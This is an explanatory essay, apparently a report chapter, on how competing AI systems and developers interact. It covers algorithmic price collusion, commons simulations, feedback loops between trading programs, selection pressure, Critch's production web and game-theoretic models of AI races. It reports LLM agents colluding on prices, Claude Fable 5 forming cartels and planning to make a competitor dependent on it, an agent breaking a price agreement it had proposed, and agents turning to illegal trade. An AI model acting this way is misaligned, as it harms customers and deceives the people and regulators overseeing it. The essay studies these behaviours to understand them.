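Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at tacit collusion on their own. Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. If both firms charged 1.92 and one then cut its price to 1.66, that firm would earn about 22% more in that period and its rival about 40%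 less. The firms therefore faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating meant keeping prices high.

Each firm set its price by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The program kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged in the last period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. After every period it updated the entry it had just used:

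new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next row)

α is the speed of learning and δ, which was 0.95, is again the weight on the next period. With α at 0.15, an old estimate of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best next estimate of 6, the new estimate is 5.15. The programs, which had no instructions to cooperate, chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table.

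The two programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, in one example by about 13%, from a shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases, so the programs had little incentive to undercut each other.

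Punishment of this kind requires a memory of past prices and some weight on future profits. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory, most of the extra profit disappeared, and when they lowered δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%. Having more firms also helped customers, but the average extra profit was still 56% with four firms, compared with 64% with three and 85% with two.

In one typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years if prices changed every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The stations did not disclose what they used, so the researchers inferred it from sudden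 changes in pricing behaviour.

Language models don't need long training to reach prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own results, and wrote notes for its next turn. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that it should cooperate. One version of the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and prices then averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The other version only repeated the emphasis on profit, and led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's.

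The agents' notes explain part of this. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from the agents whose instructions led to higher prices. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. A shopkeeper who used such an agent might not know that it was keeping prices high. GPT-4 said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level.

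Results in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) suggest that collusion depends heavily on how a company sets up its agent. The paper studied a market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard learning programs ended near the competitive price in 25 of 28 pairings. But language model agents that set a price every period, after reading the full history of their rival's prices, kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, from a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a very high price, the other sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win customers back. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this behaviour.

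Newer models are not necessarily less prone to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), far-sighted agents based on a recent closed model raised prices by 57%, compared with 22% for the older DeepSeek-R1. In one version of the experiment, plainly instructing agents not to collude turned a price rise into a 29% fall. However, in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues cite other work in which such instructions failed once collusion was profitable enough. Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing the market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they could sell several products.

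AI agents that can communicate sometimes openly agree to fix prices, but they don't always keep to the agreement. In a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, three models managed competing vending machines and could email each other. According to a news report quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

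### Overuse of shared resources

Restraint in using a fishery or a computer network helps everyone who depends on it, unlike restraint among sellers, which hurts their customers. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each, every month, forever. If one of them takes 20, only 40 tonnes remain, and these grow to 80. For the lake to refill, the five can catch only 30 tonnes the next month, 4 fewer each than usual. The greedy fisher still comes out 6 tonnes ahead, while the other four lose 4 each. If all five take 20 for the same reason, the lake is empty after a month.

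GovSim, the simulation in which the best of 15 language models saved the resource in only 54% of runs, works much like this. Its agents alternate between choosing a catch and discussing it, for up to 12 simulated months. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) found that agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four months longer. This suggests that many failures happened because agents didn't work out the consequences of their choices, something better models should find easier to do.

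Those models are now old, and later work with GovSim has not fully moved to newer ones. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 and open models of a similar generation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is a more informative extension. It let five agents propose and vote on rules, and the simulation enforced the result. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. Good rules can stop people or programs from wasting a surplus. The advantage vanished when there was too little fish to feed all five, because no rule about sharing could have kept them all alive.

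Better reasoning doesn't remove the incentive to take too much, either. The Anthropic agents that flooded a shared system with requests were newer than any of the models originally tested in GovSim, but they had no other way to coordinate.

### Feedback loops among fast traders

The best-known example of a feedback loop between trading programs is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. Worries about Greek debt were already pushing share prices down that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a kind of bet on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

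High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts. Such firms try not to hold much for long, so they soon began to sell too, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the rule means selling 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

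The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In 15 seconds just after 2:45, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, because many automated traders had shut down when they detected unusual prices. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At one point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. By about 3 p.m. most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

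People still disagree about the cause. The exchange disputed the emphasis on the fund's order, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he never meant to fulfil, including on that day. But the loop could have amplified a shock from either source without any program malfunctioning, and the fall was too fast for people to diagnose while it was happening.

The trading programs of 2010 followed simple rules. A modern AI agent might notice that a large company's shares are unlikely to be worth only a penny, and buy some. Or it might conclude that other traders have information it lacks, and sell. If many traders used the same underlying model, they could all reach that conclusion and sell at the same time.

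### Selection for systems that win

Competition also affects which AI systems survive. Suppose one trading system obeys the law and earns 5% a year, while another cheats without getting caught and earns 8%. If they start with equal funds and reinvest everything, the cheating system controls about 64% of the money after 20 years, although neither system has changed its behaviour. The shift will be much faster if owners compare the results and switch to the system that earns more.

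Andon Labs' simulations illustrate this choice. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its recent predecessors but earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8 in these tests, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

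These results come from a small number of simulated runs, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently in a real shop. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse collusion mostly to avoid the consequences. An agent with that motive may stop refusing when it expects no penalty.

Competitive pressure can also change how an agent behaves before it goes out of business. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and agents that were losing money often chose harmful ways to earn it back, including illegal online trade.

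Selection doesn't always favour bad conduct. Customers avoid sellers who cheat them, courts impose fines, and a developer whose model breaks the law may lose business. In the example above, a fine that cost the cheat more than 3% of its funds each year would remove its advantage. Which conduct succeeds depends on the environment, and in large part on whether anyone can detect the cheating.

### The production web

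Andrew Critch, who had argued that controlling each AI system separately would leave much of the danger in place, described how this kind of selection could affect a whole economy. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), technology companies sell software that automates management. Companies that use it make decisions faster and pull ahead of those that don't. Largely automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction, electricity and precision manufacturing, until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web.

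At first people benefit. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and workers who lose their jobs leave with generous payments. But the companies make deals too quickly for banks or regulators to follow, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve them. It is also hard to take a company to court for producing too much too cheaply. By the time people realise that the web of companies is not working for their long-term survival, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It gradually uses up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

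In Critch's second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. All three versions have the same outcome. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than holding back one member.

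Competition keeps the production web going because a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does. Fixing or closing a single company would therefore achieve little, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems. He sees a race between AI developers to lower their safety standards as another such process.

### Would aligned firms turn against their owners?

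In the discussion of Critch's post, other researchers objected that even if each company's AI really tried to do what its shareholders want, it would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it could. But its profits would belong to the shareholders, who want to eat and breathe. If oxygen became scarce, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as to build a new factory. The objectors asked at what point such a system would use its resources against its owners. They concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the remedy is to align each of them.

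They added that caring for people is cheap. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its owners, and that growth is proportional to reinvestment. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that company has grown about 6,900-fold, keeping 69% of its relative size. Aligned systems would also warn governments about an approaching catastrophe, and a handful of powerful governments could agree to prevent it.

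Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act with fewer meetings. The system may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all stopped, but they fail to agree, and competition law may discourage them from trying. Small departures from what people care about also add up. If each decision had a 99.99% chance of preserving what people care about, the chance that a million independent decisions all did so would be practically zero.

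The objectors answered that a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "misalignment" means. Their more important disagreement is about how much human supervision slows growth. In the calculation above, a company that gave up 4% of its growth kept most of its relative size. If supervision halved its rate of growth instead, it would grow only 100-fold while the others grew 10,000-fold, and would shrink to 1% of its former share. Critch's story is plausible if humans greatly slow down the systems they supervise and nobody can enforce a common limit, but much less plausible if aligned systems can explain themselves quickly and honestly.

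*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, adds a reason to worry even if every AI system obeys its principal. The paper argues that companies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do this work, institutions lose a practical reason to treat people well, and strikes and mass resignations lose their force. The paper compares this to the history of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them as a result.

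An AI system could serve its shareholders faithfully while most people, who own few shares, lost their wages and then their political influence. The shareholders might not be safe for long either, because property rights depend on courts and governments that could also come to rely on AI systems. If people lost influence over one institution, they would find it harder to correct the others. For instance, rich automated companies could use their money to influence the law.

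The weakness of the argument is that people can see much of this coming while they still have votes, property and command of the police, and aligned AI systems could help them organise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues offer a mechanism and historical parallels but don't measure how fast the mechanism would work, so their case is much stronger as a reason to watch for the loss of influence than as a forecast.

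### What competing systems could improve

AI agents could also make agreements possible that now cost too much to negotiate. Suppose pollution from a factory does $30 of harm to each of 1,000 households, and a filter that would prevent it costs $10,000. Together the households would gain $20,000 by paying for the filter. If negotiating costs each household $25 in time and legal advice, the total is $25,000, which is more than they would gain. If an AI agent can negotiate for $1 per household, the deal leaves them $19,000 better off. The deal could still fail if some households refused to pay in the hope that the others would.

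A trusted AI mediator could help parties bargain when each has private information. A buyer and a seller could each tell it their true limit in confidence, and it could report whether a deal was possible without revealing either number. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under quite general conditions, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade of this kind without an outside subsidy, because each side can gain by misstating its limit. A mediator could still do better than most haggling. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a related use in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They had a language model draft statements for groups that disagreed about political questions in Britain, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

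Monitoring is probably the most powerful of these benefits, and it is also the closest to the dangers. An agent that watches a fishery day and night can spot the first boat to exceed its quota, which makes an agreement to protect the fish much easier to keep. Competitors can likewise use agents to spot the first discount, which makes high prices easier to sustain. Calvano and colleagues' programs could sustain high prices only when they remembered what the other had charged, and in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, the agents that kept prices high were those that read their rivals' full price histories.

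## Why do companies and states race to build advanced AI, and must they?

AI developers compete with each other, as their systems do. Companies want to release the best model first to win customers, investors and researchers, and governments fear that a rival state will reach superintelligence before they do. Safety tests take time, so a developer afraid of losing has a reason to cut them short.

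### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for a national race to four assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans at every cognitive task. The assumptions are that such AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. A state that accepts all four should speed up its own work and try to slow its rivals down. It faces a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's first table, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

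Supporters of racing also argue that the sooner powerful AI arrives, the sooner it can help to cure diseases. They add that safety researchers may learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and can use the powerful ones to help with safety research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever has a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety.

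### A model of racing and safety

The best-known model of an AI race gives some support to Aschenbrenner's last point. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety effort *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

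A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of a safe success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as

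*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety effort of at most 0.3 without giving the other team a reason to overtake it, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, that limit rises to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the other team could win with a safety effort of just under 0.5. Winning would be worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind, and the risk of disaster would be 50%.

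A larger lead makes the race safer in this model. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. But the model takes both the lead and the enmity as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a team makes enemies by trying to get ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that capability matters a lot and a team gains little by skipping precautions. For µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

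| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk because they bring the top two closer together. The average gap between first and second place is a third of the full range with two teams and a sixth with five. More information is also dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing would only slightly improve its chance of winning by accepting extra danger. Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams can make the race safer, since only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

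AI companies today are closest to the bottom row of the table, because public tests show them roughly how their capabilities compare. But the finding covers only knowledge of capability. Knowing how careful a rival is could have the opposite effect if it helped both sides keep an agreement.

The model's gloomy results depend on four assumptions: the first team to finish takes the whole prize, precautions only slow a team down, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and the teams can't make agreements. If customers refused to buy unsafe products, for example, precautions would help a company's score as well as hurt it.

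### Would a worse disaster make developers more careful?

One might expect the race to stop once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying a system worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. The system is safe with probability π, deployment costs *I*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two can expect:

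leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

For example, let π be 0.8, *I* be 10 and *D* be 100. A player will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. If the prize is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper threshold would rise to 262.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

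Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. In a nuclear standoff, however, nobody dies if neither side strikes, and the prospect of a worse war makes both sides more cautious. Tan contrasts the result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which fear of disaster can keep both sides from racing. They modelled the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way.

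In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a worse disaster makes teams more careful. The model measures enmity, *e*, relative to how bad a disaster would be. If a team values its own victory at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9, then *e* is only 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. The second team can win only by taking greater risks than the leader, so it has more to fear from a terrible disaster. A real developer is in Tan's situation if its rival is about to release an equally safe system, and closer to Armstrong and colleagues' if it would have to skip months of testing to win.

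Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer in the numerical example thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 10, which cancels the cost of deployment, so it will race for any prize, however small. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in this way, but at most one of them can be right that their own company is the safest.

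Tan would stop the race by changing what the players stand to gain or lose. In the example, a liability of 200 for the leader, or a 40% share of the prize for the follower, would raise the lower threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Tan concedes that no company could put up collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so liability would work better for accidents that society can survive.

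Tan also predicts that a serious but limited AI accident would do little to slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. This is probably too strong, because an accident could also make developers less confident that their systems are safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold would double to 25. An accident might even persuade each side that the other was now willing to wait.

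### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan because in its model a state's caution can reduce the danger. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. The 15% is a rough figure from surveys of AI experts. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe −*C*, and a safe loss 0 if the winner takes everything. The quantity σ measures how uncertain the race's outcome is. When σ is small, even a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

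For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds.

| Conditions | Chance that a lone racer wins | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 82% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 68% | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.05 | 95% | *C* above 2.2 | *C* above 53 |
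| Loser keeps 0.3, σ = 0.1 | 82% | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states will race if they think *C* is 1. If they think it is 5, each wants to do whatever the other does, so a pause will last only if they trust each other. If they think it is 10, each will pause whatever the other does. The third row comes close to Tan's result. There, a state that pauses while its rival races will almost certainly lose, so its pause does very little to prevent a catastrophe. Only an enormous fear of catastrophe would make it pause alone, but a moderate fear is enough if its rival pauses too.

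A state that has fallen behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose that σ is 0.1, the winner takes all and one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a racer gains by cutting precautions. The leader will pause whatever its rival does if *C* is above 1.4, but the trailing state will race while the leader pauses unless *C* is above 3.6. Between these values, the leader's pause gives the trailing state, the more reckless of the two, its best chance of winning.

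The model assumes that a pause guarantees safety, which a real one would not, and that states choose only once. In practice, a pause depends on how much political leaders fear a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but they point to polls, open letters and government summits since 2023 as signs of growing concern. Most of the polls are American, and they don't show what the leaders of either superpower would give up. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also leaves open whether the conditions for a self-interested pause exist today.

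### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that strong could also kill its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in command of it could overrule their own parliament and courts. If AI progress is too gradual to give anyone such an advantage, other states can keep up, and there is much less reason to race.

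They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, the second game in the opening section, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else and arms only because it doubts the other. This conclusion depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. A government that believed it could control superintelligence and prevent an attack would rather race alone than see both sides hold back, so it would face the prisoner's dilemma instead. Its citizens might disagree, since they would be exposed to the dangers and might not share in the power.

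Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the risk of catastrophe. This makes a mutual race worse, but each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects and a small lead may not bring dominance. A lone racer now does no better than a state in a mutual pause, so they argue that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

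But with these payoffs, restraint only ties with racing if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. If the lone racer got 2.5 instead, restraint would be better for a state that was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they expect cooperation to bring further benefits that would make mutual restraint better than racing alone.

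Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the claim that faster progress helps safety research. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI systems is current for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study and use it before a more dangerous one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a system fails them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

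Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They say his plan requires China to let the United States get far ahead, and the American government to care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. Dung also co-wrote the moratorium paper, so these papers are not fully independent.

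### Did developers and governments behave like racers in 2026?

Companies made two notable delays in 2026, and neither fits the simplest race model well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei says that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and that no incident prompted it. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He adds that American companies are rarely more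 than a few months apart.

OpenAI's newest model had almost caught up with Anthropic's by then. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with so small a lead takes almost no precautions unless enmity is very low. Enmity may be that low here, since one American company may not think it a disaster if another wins. Anthropic may also have hoped that others would follow. But part of the delay is compatible with racing, because better security stops rivals from catching up by stealing the technology.

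The delay may also have required little sacrifice. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued meanwhile. The company was willing to give up something for caution, but this did very little to slow the field as a whole.

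OpenAI's delay came earlier, in September, when the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A company that cared only about being first would have released it. Commercial self-interest could also explain the decision, though, because a model that deceives its users is a bad product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

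Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would like the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Players in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma would want such a rule because it would bind their rivals as well, so the companies' statements can't show which game they are in. Unilateral delays are better evidence because a company that delays alone gives something up.

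Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

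The race model assumes that teams can't make binding agreements, and fear of suits like this one could help to make that true. The suit does not show that the companies agreed on anything, but the subscribers' suspicion is not absurd. A joint slowdown resembles a cartel because sellers hold back a product that customers want. Unlike a cartel, though, it might protect customers from a disaster, a benefit that a court would find hard to measure. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

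American restrictions on chips look more like the actions of a racer, who by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition tries to slow its rivals. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without having to import them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

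But American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the winner of the race would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy such chips.

Chip controls increase the leader's lead, which makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they may also increase enmity, which makes it more dangerous. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster would rise from 40% to 55%. Of the leader's rivals, only the one in second place affects its safety in the model. Anthropic's closest rival is another American company, so holding back Chinese developers gives Anthropic little extra time for safety tests.

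### Is "arms race" the right name?

Some researchers think the comparison with an arms race is mistaken. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses throughout the economy, whereas a missile is useful only against an enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a country is unlikely to turn a lead in AI into military dominance quickly. Such technologies take decades to spread through factories, offices and armies, and other countries adopt them in the meantime. A race also needs a finishing line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", even though all countries want to grow richer. On this view, a country would gain more from helping its companies and hospitals use AI than from reaching some level of capability a few months before others.

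The behaviour of states offers some support. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers published many leading models for anyone to use. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that China was still not obviously speaking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors linked to the United States created almost all of the story of a race with China. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, however, and it is also mixed. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, for example, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

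One good objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI systems may increasingly design better AI systems. If they do, a lead of a few months could grow before the technology spreads, and the first state to have superintelligence might gain an advantage that no country got from electrification. Using AI to design better AI could resemble the atomic bomb even if most other uses resemble electricity. Companies can also race with no military advantage at stake, as long as the first to release a product gets a large reward.

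Believing that a race exists may also be enough to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In a trust dilemma, a false report that the other side is racing can end a state's restraint, and the report becomes true once both states act on it.

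## Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A state that is losing an AI race can try to catch up or try to stop the leader. As the example of shifting power showed, a state in decline may prefer to fight early. Sabotaging the rival's AI project would harm the state less than war would, provided that the sabotage worked and did not start a war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

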